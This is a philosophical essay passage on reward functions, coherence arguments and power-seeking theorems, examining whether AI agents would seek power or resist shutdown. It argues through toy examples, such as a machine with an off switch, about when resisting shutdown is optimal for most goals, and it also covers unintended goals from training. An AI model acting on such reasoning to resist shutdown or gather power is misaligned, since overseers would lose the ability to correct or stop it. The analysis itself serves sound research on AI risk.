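A *state* is a description of the agent's current situation. For any fixed rule that says what to do in each state, we can give the agent a reward of 1 when it follows the rule and 0 when it does not. The rule is then optimal in every state, whatever the environment is like. This is the point-per-match function again, except that the reward now depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call such a reward *Markov*. Even with this restriction, the claim that a fixed rule maximises some reward is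 empty, because the reward can still contain a copy of the rule. Bowling and colleagues complain that if a goal is simply a way of behaving, then pursuing it intelligently may require only following the policy that defines it.

Copying a rule into a reward also loses our useful ability to combine goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, imagine a rat that wants a large cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the large cheese and a small pink one in another. If we add a reward for each cheese, the rat's best plan is to collect all three. If we instead average the rat's two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. Adding two rewards, one for following each route, does not help either. Where the routes differ, a step along either one earns a point, so the rat has no particular reason to collect both small cheeses.

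Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank an agent's possible behaviours in the same order. On this view, we can ask whether rewards can express what we want, and Markov rewards sometimes cannot.

### The watchman's two doors

A watchman makes two rounds a night and checks one of two doors on each. His employer wants him to check both doors, in either order, so the only acceptable policies are "left, then right" and "right, then left". If the state records only which round it is, can the employer write a Markov reward that makes exactly those two policies optimal?

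Write $r_1(L)$ for the reward for checking the left door on the first round, $r_2(R)$ for checking the right door on the second, and so on. Then $V(LR) = r_1(L) + r_2(R)$, and the other three policies have similar totals. Each of the four rewards appears once on each side of this equation:

$$V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR)$$

Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with a total of M each. The two unacceptable policies then add up to 2M. Neither can be worth more than M, because M is the maximum, so each is worth exactly M and all four policies are optimal. The employer can't even make both acceptable policies better than the other two, because the left side of the equation would then be greater than the right. Discounting the second round doesn't help, since it shrinks the same rewards on both sides.

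This is a version of an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which shows that the same difficulty arises whatever the discount factor is and however actions lead from one state to another. The paper also describes a less interesting failure, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. They earn the same total from the start, so no reward can make one better than the other by that measure. The matching reward makes the chosen rule optimal, but any rule that differs from it only in unreachable states is optimal too.

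To estimate how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each variation they tried. In nearly every variation, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

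The employer's simplest solution is to record in the state which door the watchman checked first, so that the second round's reward can depend on whether he checks the other one. *Reward machines*, which are reward functions with a small memory, do much the same thing. The employer could also use a formula in *temporal logic*, a language for statements about what happens over time, such as "he eventually checks the left door and eventually checks the right". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines and temporal logic can both express an ordering like the employer's, which Markov rewards cannot. But when neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, a temporal logic formula can only divide policies into two groups, so it cannot rank three of them as good, better and best.

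The employer could also keep two running totals and require at least one point in each.

| Policy | Points for left | Points for right | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, then right | 1 | 1 | yes |
| right, then left | 1 | 1 | yes |
| left twice | 2 | 0 | no |
| right twice | 0 | 2 | no |

Both totals use Markov rewards, but no single Markov reward can replace them. Bowling and colleagues mention a general proof by Miura that several Markov rewards can express more than a single one can.

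The claim that a Markov reward expresses a task can be false, but watching one acceptable behaviour does not test it, because the claim is about all the behaviours that would be acceptable. If we see the watchman check the left door and then the right, we can find a reward that fits what he did. The problem appears only when we learn that the other order would have been just as good.

### Five conditions on a goal

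Bowling and colleagues prove exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over gambles whose outcomes are histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms, the first four of which are the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

| Axiom | What it requires | Preferences that violate it |
|---|---|---|
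| Completeness | for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | preferences never run in a circle | A over B, B over C and C over A |
| Independence | mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better | Allais's choices, or a limit on average risk |
| Continuity | some gamble on the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one | a ban on lying that no gain can outweigh |
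| Temporal γ-indifference | adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | the employer's preferences about doors |

The fifth axiom ensures that the reward does not need a memory. If it holds along with the others, the value of a history that starts with the step t and continues with h is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

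The first step adds its own reward and may discount later rewards, but it cannot change which continuation is better. For the employer, though, the better continuation does depend on the first step. If the left door is checked first, it is better to check the right door next, and vice versa.

Without the fifth axiom, we can still define the reward at each step as the increase in the utility of the history so far. These increases add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. The watchman would earn 0 for the first door and 1 for the second if it was different from the first. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward hypothesis then follows trivially from the first four axioms, but to work out the reward, the agent or somebody else may have to remember everything that has happened.

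A reasonable goal can violate independence if it includes a limit on average risk. A taxi company, for example, might want to earn as much as possible while keeping its average daily risk at 1 or below.

| Plan for the day | Earnings | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| slow route | 40 | 1 |
| fast route | 100 | 2 |
| stay parked | 0 | 0 |

The company prefers the slow route to the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit. If each route is mixed with an equal chance of staying parked, the slow mixture earns 20 on average with a risk of 0.5, and the fast mixture earns 50 with a risk of 1. The fast mixture is within the limit, so the company now prefers it. Its best policy is to toss a coin each day between driving fast and staying parked. No single reward can make this coin toss better than both of the plans it mixes, just as no utility function could make choosing at random the little machine's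 only best policy.

### What would a critic of closed values reject?

Completeness is the obvious axiom to reject for critics who think people do not rank all their values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* asks how we would put a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. It suggests that researchers keep using rewards, but recognise what a reward function rules out and consider other languages for goals.

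A critic who believes in absolute boundaries would reject continuity. If no gain can justify a lie, then a gamble with even the slightest chance of a lie is worse than a modest honest result, and no probability makes the two equally good. One alternative is a *lexicographic* ranking, which compares options on the most important value first and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for rewards of this kind. Few critics would give up transitivity, and adding more of the past to the state often restores the fifth axiom.

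Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate completeness and independence. Evolution produces grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. Each only has to survive and reproduce, which Hamidi and Deacon regard as a minimum to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. They conclude that no complete ranking, and so no single reward, can represent this goal.

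This argument is not convincing. Nobody has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper, so the lack of a ranking between them is little evidence about the preferences of either. And a minimum requirement does give a complete ranking. If histories in which the organism survives count as 1 and all others count as 0, any two histories can be compared, although many are equally good.

Hamidi and Deacon's case against independence is stronger. They liken an animal's drives to keep its temperature, acidity and water within limits to constraints like the taxi company's. But the company's limit applies to an average, and an animal that overheats on Monday cannot make up for it by being cool on Tuesday. If the limits apply to each history separately, a utility function can give a low value to every history in which the animal goes outside them, and independence holds. The animal would break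 independence only if it put a limit on its overall risk of death and accepted more risk in one situation because it faced less in another.

None of the five axioms covers the objection that acting can change an agent's values. The axioms apply to an agent that already has preferences over every possible history made from a fixed set of observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues deliberately start with goals and let the environment determine which histories can happen. When she sat down, the woman at the machine had no preference about what she would discover in B, and discovering it did not violate transitivity or continuity. A critic could therefore accept every axiom as a condition on settled values and deny that hers were settled.

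*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* comes close to this complaint. It objects that researchers treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, and argues that they should study agents that keep adapting. Hamidi and Deacon suggest evolution as a model. In *novelty search*, a program keeps candidates because they differ from earlier ones, whether or not they are closer to some target. One could say that it maximises novelty, but what counts as novel changes with every candidate it keeps. A Markov reward for novelty would need a state that includes everything the program has found so far.

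### The reward in training and the goal it produces

Even if a reward function perfectly expresses what engineers want, the agent they train with it may want something else, or nothing at all. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent optimises. In many learning algorithms, the reward is a number that determines how much to change the agent's settings. A simple version of the update is

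$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here θ stands for the settings, a is the action the agent just took, R is the reward that followed, and α controls the size of the change. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely.

Suppose the machine with the off switch is on and chooses each letter with a probability of one third. It outputs *a*, and the engineers give it a reward of 1. If each letter has its own adjustable score and α is 1, a single update raises the probability of *a* to about 58 per cent and lowers the others to about 21 per cent each. After many updates, the machine almost always outputs *a*. This process doesn't require the machine to represent the reward or know that there is one, which is why the trained machine kept producing *a* after someone swapped the cables.

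The process also responds only to actions that the agent tries. Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs typically assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that tried everything would soon break, and a language model could never try every possible answer. So the guarantee does not apply to them, and what they learn depends on which actions they happened to try during training.

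One could object that people use these algorithms because they work. If engineers put the reward in one place and the agent reliably goes there, "it maximises reward" is a fair description of how the agent behaves in training. But it is only a guess about what the agent will do in new circumstances, where the reward may be separated from the things that accompanied it in training, as doors and redness were separated in the maze.

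Turner's argument does not rule out agents that care about reward. Suppose engineers train an agent on thousands of tasks with different rewards, and the agent can find out how they score each one. Working out what the engineers reward and then doing it would earn reward on almost every task, so training might strengthen that habit more than any other. The resulting agent could seek reward quite generally. Whether this has happened in a particular system is an empirical question, and its designers' use of a reward does not answer it.

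Engineers also use rewards to help an agent learn. Abel and colleagues distinguish these "bread crumbs" from rewards that define the task. The engineers who gave the little machine 0.5 for staying on and 1 for bringing about A may have cared only about A. But the update treats both rewards the same way, so it could leave the machine with a tendency to stay on even when A is unavailable.

More recent work on goals is compatible with Turner's claim but does not test it. Hamidi and Deacon distinguish the persistence that evolution favours from the aims that serve it, such as finding food. A bacterium can pursue food without representing survival. Abel and Ho describe a goal as a mental state that combines with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour. By that standard, the reward used to train a machine is its goal only if the machine represents that reward and uses it to choose. A machine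 that has only acquired a habit would have no such goal, however much reward the habit earned.

"Reward is enough" could therefore be right about training and still leave open what the trained system's goals are. Engineers might create a highly intelligent agent by maximising a reward, and the agent's goal might be that reward, something that usually accompanied it, or a mixture of things that nobody intended.

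## What do the classical arguments for AI risk lose?

A machine that lets its operators switch it off can be a utility maximiser too, so the case for AI risk has to explain why we should expect a machine that resists. The best-known argument has four steps:

1. Highly capable agents avoid choices that needlessly cost them things they want.
2. Agents that avoid such choices maximise expected utility.
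3. Agents that maximise expected utility pursue goals.
4. Agents that pursue goals seek power, such as money, computers and control over their own off switch.

Shah gives a similar version in a comment on a post by Grace, and says he used to hear arguments that amounted to it fairly often. Critics have objected to every step after the first.

### Paying to go round in circles

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, explains why capable agents might maximise expected utility. Suppose a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a mushroom slice, and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free. She accepts each time and ends up with mushroom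 again, one cent poorer, so a hundred rounds would cost her a dollar.

Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The customer has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning another strategy was better for her in some respect and worse in none. She could have kept both the slice and the cent.

Inconsistent prices have the same effect. Yudkowsky's Alice makes three trades:

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
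| Alice starts with | 8 | 1 |
| gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who bought two oranges for four apples each, then sold one for two apples and the other for three. If she had made no trades, she would have three more apples and just as many oranges. More generally, he claims that if no set of relative values fits a person's trades, some other trades would have left them with more. He extends this reasoning to gambles and argues that agents who avoid dominated strategies must weigh outcomes by something that behaves like probability.

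The argument assumes that Alice wants apples. Yudkowsky is clear about this, and also that the argument reveals little about anyone's mind. In another of his examples, a hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. If he succeeds, his decisions will fit some consistent price per life, such as $500,000, though he may never have thought of a price. The argument also can't show that he must want to save as many lives as possible.

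Yudkowsky also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, we may be unable to spot its remaining inconsistencies, so it might make sense to treat it as coherent.

### A maximiser that wants nothing in particular

Shah argues that an agent can maximise expected utility without pursuing goals. His twitching robot maximises a utility function, yet it doesn't seem to want anything. Nobody can exploit it, because it has no preferences, in the ordinary sense, that a trade could frustrate. Similarly, if trading in circles is the pizza customer's favourite way to spend an afternoon, she isn't being exploited when she pays a cent to do it.

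Shah suggests testing the argument from the theorem to AI risk on an AI that can predict everything with certainty. If the argument works at all, it should work for this AI. But without uncertainty, the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions require little more than that the AI's preferences do not run in a circle. It would be very surprising if we could infer from this alone that the AI would try to take over the world.

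The same objection weakens another classical argument, that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. Shah imagines a function that gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others. If engineers mistakenly give 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong, but the worst result is a stubbed toe. The warning is more plausible for functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care if their experiences are real, but those functions already describe an agent with goals.

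Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that training would remove preferences for trading in circles, because a system that engineers reward for its results gets less reward when it wastes resources. This seems right, but it adds the premise that engineers reward results. That premise gives us a reason to expect a machine to care about results, which the coherence argument did not.

Another reply is that coherence arguments were only supposed to describe how an agent with goals would choose. Shah accepts this version. He also thinks Grace's argument that weak goals tend to become stronger makes sense, though he is unsure how strong the effect is. He rejects only the inference from intelligence to having goals.

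*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program is usually to ask what somebody trying to win would do. To predict the twitching robot, we can write a short program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and chose whichever action had the consequences of the robot's twitching would be longer and no more accurate.

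Shah answers that this definition is too broad. Many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, but they need not worry that their laptops will take over the world. The definition works better if we use the shortest program that predicts the system, because the answer then depends less on what the person predicting knows. But another reader points out a practical problem. We may have to work out how an AI design would behave to find out whether it is best modelled as a maximiser, and we could then check directly whether it would deceive us.

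The claim that a system is best predicted as a maximiser could be false, and it is false for the robot. A defender who adopts this definition therefore replaces the empty premise with one that needs evidence.

### The egg and the wedding album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the step from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that none of the theorems people cite for this step supports it.

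| Result | What it establishes | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | expected utility can represent an agent's preferences exactly when they meet four axioms | it doesn't mention losses |
| Savage's theorem | a similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | it doesn't mention losses |
| Dutch book arguments | an agent whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability can end up with bets that guarantee a loss | they restrict beliefs, not preferences |
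| complete class theorem | a rule for acting on observations avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

So completeness needs its own argument, and some philosophers have tried to provide one with a money pump. Suppose a collector would rather have a Fabergé egg and a dollar than the egg alone, but does not rank either of these against her lost wedding album. She starts with the egg and the dollar and trades them for the album. She then trades the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer.

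Thornley points out that nothing in her preferences made her accept both trades. She could follow a rule of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she turned down earlier. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would then keep the album rather than trade it for the egg alone. This rule would stop her from ending up with the egg but not the dollar, and she would still have no ranking of the egg against the album.

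This rule never makes her choose something she likes less than an available alternative, provided that she knows which trades are coming, can reason about what she will do later, and has no circular preferences. Suppose she has turned down the egg and the dollar and must now choose between two other things. The rule could force her to take the worse one only if she liked the better one less than the egg and the dollar. But then she must like both things less than what she turned down, and if she had foreseen this choice, she would have kept the egg and the dollar.

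In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson defends money pumps against this kind of escape. He argues that there are problems with avoiding them by being *resolute*, which means sticking to a plan even when one would now prefer to abandon it. But Thornley's rule requires less than this, because the collector does not prefer the egg alone to the album when she turns it down. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms assume completeness.

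A lack of foresight causes more trouble. Suppose the collector has only the egg, and could trade it for the album and then trade the album for the egg and a dollar. If she doesn't see the second trade coming, she may decline the first and miss the dollar. A comment under *Why not subagents*, which calls Thornley's rule the Caprice Rule, grants that she has to look ahead in such cases and considers the objection that real agents are sometimes short-sighted. But completing her preferences might not help, because a short-sighted collector who preferred the egg to the album would decline the first trade too.

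One reader of Thornley's post replied that Thornley would have to argue more convincingly against completeness and consider other ways to establish the conclusion. That is reasonable if Thornley wants to show that advanced AI will have incomplete preferences. But to show a gap in the classical argument, he only needs an example of an agent that avoids sure losses without a complete ranking, such as the collector.

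Shah says that every agent maximises some utility function, whereas Thornley says that some sensible agents maximise none. These claims are compatible because Shah and Thornley count different things as outcomes. If the collector's whole history of trades is the outcome, a utility function fits everything she does. But if the only outcomes are the album, the egg, and the egg with a dollar, no utility function can express that she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone and does not rank either against the album.

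The classical argument has a problem however it defines outcomes. If outcomes are histories, it is easy to show that an agent maximises expected utility, but this does not imply that the agent has goals. If outcomes come from a short list, maximising expected utility implies much more, but an agent can avoid losses without doing so.

### Health points

Grace tried to avoid the problem of fitted functions by distinguishing behaviour that merely looks coherent from behaviour that is coherent given an agent's actual preferences and beliefs. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that we do not know what these are. He thinks we mainly need an explanation of what it would mean for a real agent to maximise expected utility, not a stronger argument that AI will do so. Grace suggests that a preference is roughly something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances.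 Ngo objects that this defines preferences by behaviour again.

He compares expected utility to health points in computer games. A character dies when its health points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good, but it would not follow that people have them. Health is real and important, but nobody has shown what the number would correspond to in a human body.

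Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that such theorems could still be very useful. He imagined theorems showing that the best way to decide which patients to treat first is to give each a number of health points, and that similar injuries always remove a similar number. These would be a great advance, he argued, even if nobody had yet defined "injury". Ngo agreed that health points could help doctors set priorities, but said that an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or digestion. He thinks people who use utilities to reason about the design of AI make the same mistake.

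Ngo's demand is easy to meet for the planning machine, which chooses by comparing four stored numbers, but much harder for a trained network, in which nobody has labelled any number as a utility. Anyone whose argument depends on what such a network is maximising has to describe what inside the network has the same role as those four numbers.

### How many goals favour staying on?

Suppose an AI has goals, but we do not know what they are. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as resources and survival. This thesis is called *instrumental convergence*.

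We can test it on the machine with the off switch by giving each of the outcomes A, B, C and D a random utility, drawn independently from the same range. Each outcome is equally likely to get the highest utility. Three of the four are available only if the machine stays on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4.

If we assign random utilities to the six histories instead, the probability falls to 1/2, because three histories start with staying on and three with allowing shutdown. The machine and its off switch haven't changed, but the function can now assign the three letters different utilities after shutdown, so shutdown no longer closes off most of what the function can reward.

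The difference grows if the machine outputs ten letters instead of one. Each letter has its own visible result while the machine is on, and the screen stays blank after shutdown.

| What the utility function can tell apart | Possibilities if on | Possibilities if off | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the last result | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| the whole series of results | 59,049 | 1 | 99.998% |
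| the whole series of results and letters | 59,049 | 59,049 | 50% |

Alex Turner found the same pattern in a larger example, in which an agent flips the pixels of an image and loses all control if it flips the first pixel at the start. Nearly all utility functions favour keeping control when they depend on what the agent observes, but when they also depend on its actions and the environment is deterministic, Turner concludes that there is no instrumental convergence without further assumptions. The best behaviour for a random utility function of this second kind tends to look like random twitching.

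*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and much-discussed paper, proves a more general result. It covers agents in environments with finitely many states, where the reward depends only on the state and the agent always follows an optimal policy. The paper defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the most reward it could get from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that leads only to D has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state that offers a choice of A, B or C has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

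The proof works by swapping rewards between states. If any reward function makes shutdown best, for example by assigning 4 to D, 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C, then swapping the rewards for D and A makes staying on best. Swapping D with B or C does the same. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four outcomes, 18 make staying on best and 6 make shutdown best. Turner and colleagues prove that something similar holds whenever the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, and find that this is common in environments where somebody can shut the agent down.

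The theorem also applies only to agents that look far enough ahead. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward for being on with the reward for being off, and each is equally likely to be higher. The agent's actual reward function may also fall outside the "most reward functions" that the theorem covers. Turner and colleagues point out that if we are certain the agent's reward function rewards only shutdown, then by their definition the shutdown state has the greatest power. They make no claim about when real AI systems might seek power, and they leave extending the theory from optimal policies to trained ones for later work.

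### Would almost any agent want power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a result that does not depend on this kind of reward. His agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of three or more outcomes. It maximises the expected utility of the final outcome and is certain that its utilities will not change. Tarsney assumes that the utilities are random, that no outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, that no range of utility functions is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly does not value every outcome equally.

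On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same gambles over outcomes and some others. We can add a letter d to our machine that leads to D when the machine is on. Staying on then offers everything that shutdown offers, so no utility function over the four outcomes can make staying on worse. With our random utilities, staying on is better three times in four. If the machine tosses a coin when the two are equally good, it stays on with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8. Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely to choose the position with more power in this sense. If the larger set of gambles extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the larger set.

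He applies this to survival. A surviving agent could do nothing, just as a destroyed one does, and so, with some idealisation, get the same result. But leaving a machine idle might not have the same result as disconnecting it, because its operators might replace a disconnected machine with something better. Without the letter d, our machine cannot reach D by staying on. We could compare its options by a looser definition that lets us relabel D as A before checking whether one set of gambles contains the other. Under that definition, Tarsney proves only that an agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less.

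Sometimes it is not even clear which of two positions gives an agent more power. Tarsney describes a choice between reducing one outcome's probability to zero and making one outcome especially likely. With four outcomes, the expected utilities are as follows:

| | Rule out one outcome, leaving the others at 1/3 each | Raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each |
|---|---|---|
| agent that values one outcome at 0 and three at 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
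| agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to reach the one good outcome. Tarsney uses this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could reliably predict which ones random agents would choose, so we would need to know something about an agent's goals to predict its choice.

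The prediction is stronger if an AI has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks we may learn a good deal from instrumental convergence about AI with such opportunities, but rather little about AI in a world where many others hold power and seeking more has serious drawbacks.

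A small calculation shows how much costs can matter. Suppose the original machine's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and resisting shutdown costs it c on the same scale. The probability that resisting is best is

$$P = \frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}$$

The share of goals that favour resisting shutdown is 75 per cent when resisting carries no penalty, about 50 per cent when the penalty, c, is 0.25, and about 27 per cent when c is 0.5. So even if most goals favour staying on, it doesn't follow that most favour resisting shutdown.

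Other philosophers doubt that the formal results support the fear of AI. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad asks how far theorems of this kind bear on whether AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. According to Tarsney, he concludes that they do not strongly support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney partly agrees, because the earlier theorems assume a lot about the agent's goals and situation. For example, the one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumes a world divided into separate regions, with set rules for how resources spent in one step produce resources for the next.

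Tarsney also discusses the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who accepts that some means are useful for most goals but does not think that power-seeking is one of them. Gallow's warning about how we define "power" is a version of the vacuity objection to utility. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's goals effectively and without giving anything up, then the claim that power is useful for one's goals is true by definition and uninteresting.

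Tarsney replies that his results are simple but not empty, because they imply that some agents would make a sacrifice or take a risk to gain power. This seems a fair answer to Gallow's charge of triviality. But the reply does not show that any real option gives an AI power in Tarsney's strict sense, and he grants that such options are rare, because nearly every choice means giving something up.

Power for one agent also does not always mean less for others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so polite that they would accept whatever anyone else suggested. Each then has absolute power over the choice of pizza without reducing anyone else's. The argument for catastrophe depends on the AI wanting different things than we do and refusing to give way.

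### Which assumptions does the argument need?

The classical argument must first assume that the AI's goals mainly concern what happens in the world rather than how the AI itself behaves. A machine may want some outcome and also dislike disobeying its operators. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. The agent might then still be more likely, on balance, to choose power.

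How much more likely staying on is to be best than shutting down depends on how strongly the AI cares about its own conduct. Suppose again that outcomes have random utilities between 0 and 1, and that a coin toss decides whether allowing shutdown adds or subtracts a fixed amount of utility. If the amount is 0.5, the probability that staying on is best falls from 75 to 62.5 per cent. If it is 1 or more, the coin alone determines which option is best, so the probability is 50 per cent. Values such as The Gradient's "promote x x-ingly", which limit how much future results can count, would make an AI care a great deal about its conduct. If designers deliberately gave it an aversion to resisting shutdown, that concern would favour allowing shutdown, instead of being equally likely to count for or against it.

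The argument also needs a reason for using a particular fixed list of outcomes, because dividing one outcome into several can change the result in either direction. When we distinguished the three letters that the machine could output after shutdown, the chance that staying on was best fell from 3/4 to 1/2. Suppose we instead divide D according to whether the operators repair, sell or scrap the machine, with each equally likely. The machine cannot choose among these, so the utility of shutdown is the average of three random utilities, while the utility of staying on is still the largest of three. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that staying on is best rises to 5/6. Anyone who counts goals therefore has to explain which differences affect the machine's utility and which ones it can control.

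Finally, we need a reason to expect some goals more than others. Not knowing an AI's goals does not imply that they were drawn at random. Tarsney says this too, and offers no argument that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals. A machine that outputs a hundred letters has about 10^48 histories, too many to store a separate random number for each, so a real AI's utility function, if it has one, must follow some simpler pattern. But "prefer A" and "always obey the off switch" are both simple, so simplicity alone does not favour goals about outcomes.

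Critics of closed values dispute several of these assumptions. The cook who notices gas has no fixed list of outcomes, and Chang's drinker has no complete ranking. The woman at the machine came to care about something new, whereas Tarsney's agent is certain that its utilities will stay the same. If advanced AI is like these people, the theorems do not apply to it directly. But some critics, such as Denizhan, think AI differs from people in this way and can only optimise within a fixed model. They dispute the classical picture of intelligence, but the machines they describe are close to the agents in the theorems.

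Even an AI with open values might want to stay on. Classical writers expect an AI to protect its present goals, since a machine that wants paperclips will get fewer of them if somebody changes its goals. An agent that welcomes new values, as the woman did, has less reason to resist such changes. But suppose a machine has no preferences yet among A, B, C and D, expects to form some, and wants to be able to act on them. If its future utilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, staying on has an expected value of 3/4 and shutdown has an expected value of 1/2. The machine would therefore choose to stay on while it does not yet know what it will want.

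## Which arguments for AI risk do without the theorem?

We can't infer from the mathematics of utility which goals a machine will have, or whether it will have any. But how developers build AI systems and what customers want from them may give us other reasons to expect dangerous goals. These arguments rest on claims about real machines, so evidence could count against them.

### A pressure to become coherent

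Shah pointed out that every behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence rules out no behaviour. Grace replies that coherence only has to make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She thinks it does, because the pressure to be coherent acts on an agent's internal processes.

In one of her examples, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one that costs $7 and includes morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting evening-only access. The owner now pays $6 a week and gets less than the $5 membership offered. Some utility function ranks this sequence first. But if the assistant weighs better memberships against money, and gives money a different weight each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and so has a reason to become consistent. If it never notices, its designers or its training might correct it, or a less wasteful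 assistant might replace it.

Grace guesses that corrections are usually small, which would explain why a corrected agent pursues goals when it could also become coherent by simply wanting to twitch. Suppose an agent sometimes treats a red ball as worth fifteen blue balls and sometimes as worth ten, so that it can lose by trading, as Yudkowsky's Alice did with her oranges. It can stop the losses by settling on twelve blue balls, which leaves it much as it was but less wasteful. It would also be coherent if it came to love the exact series of losing trades, but few correction processes would end there.

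The pressure toward coherence has limits. An agent that values red balls at fifteen on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, so it has no reason of its own to change. Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many still make the choices Allais described.

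Grace (2022) takes these doubts further in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She calls a machine that pushes towards a result without maximising a utility function a *pseudo-agent*. A thermostat is a very simple one. At the other extreme, a system might keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Between them is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might do its job reliably, but none of its rules would lead it to examine its own consistency.

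Even an agent that tries to correct its inconsistent preferences may fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that its preference for oranges over pears conflicts with its other preferences, and decides to value the two equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

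Customers may not want a full maximiser either. If a slightly wrong utility function leads a maximiser to do things its users hate, they have a reason to buy something less single-minded. Grace compares them to employers, who often prefer rule-following staff to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

So a pressure of unknown strength has to push machines past a threshold that nobody has located. If the pressure is too weak, Grace says, we might never see an incoherent AI make itself more coherent, or training produce an agent by accident. It would also count against the argument if more capable systems were no more consistent in their choices than less capable ones. In 2022 she also thought it possible that most demand would be for systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture. Developers have since put great effort into agents that carry out long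 tasks by themselves, so the argument from demand now looks stronger.

### Agents that finish long jobs

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a 2023 post by Nate Soares, argues that an AI cannot become good at long tasks without also behaving as if it wanted things. Long plans repeatedly run into obstacles, and an agent that switched to a new target at each obstacle would seldom reach its original one.

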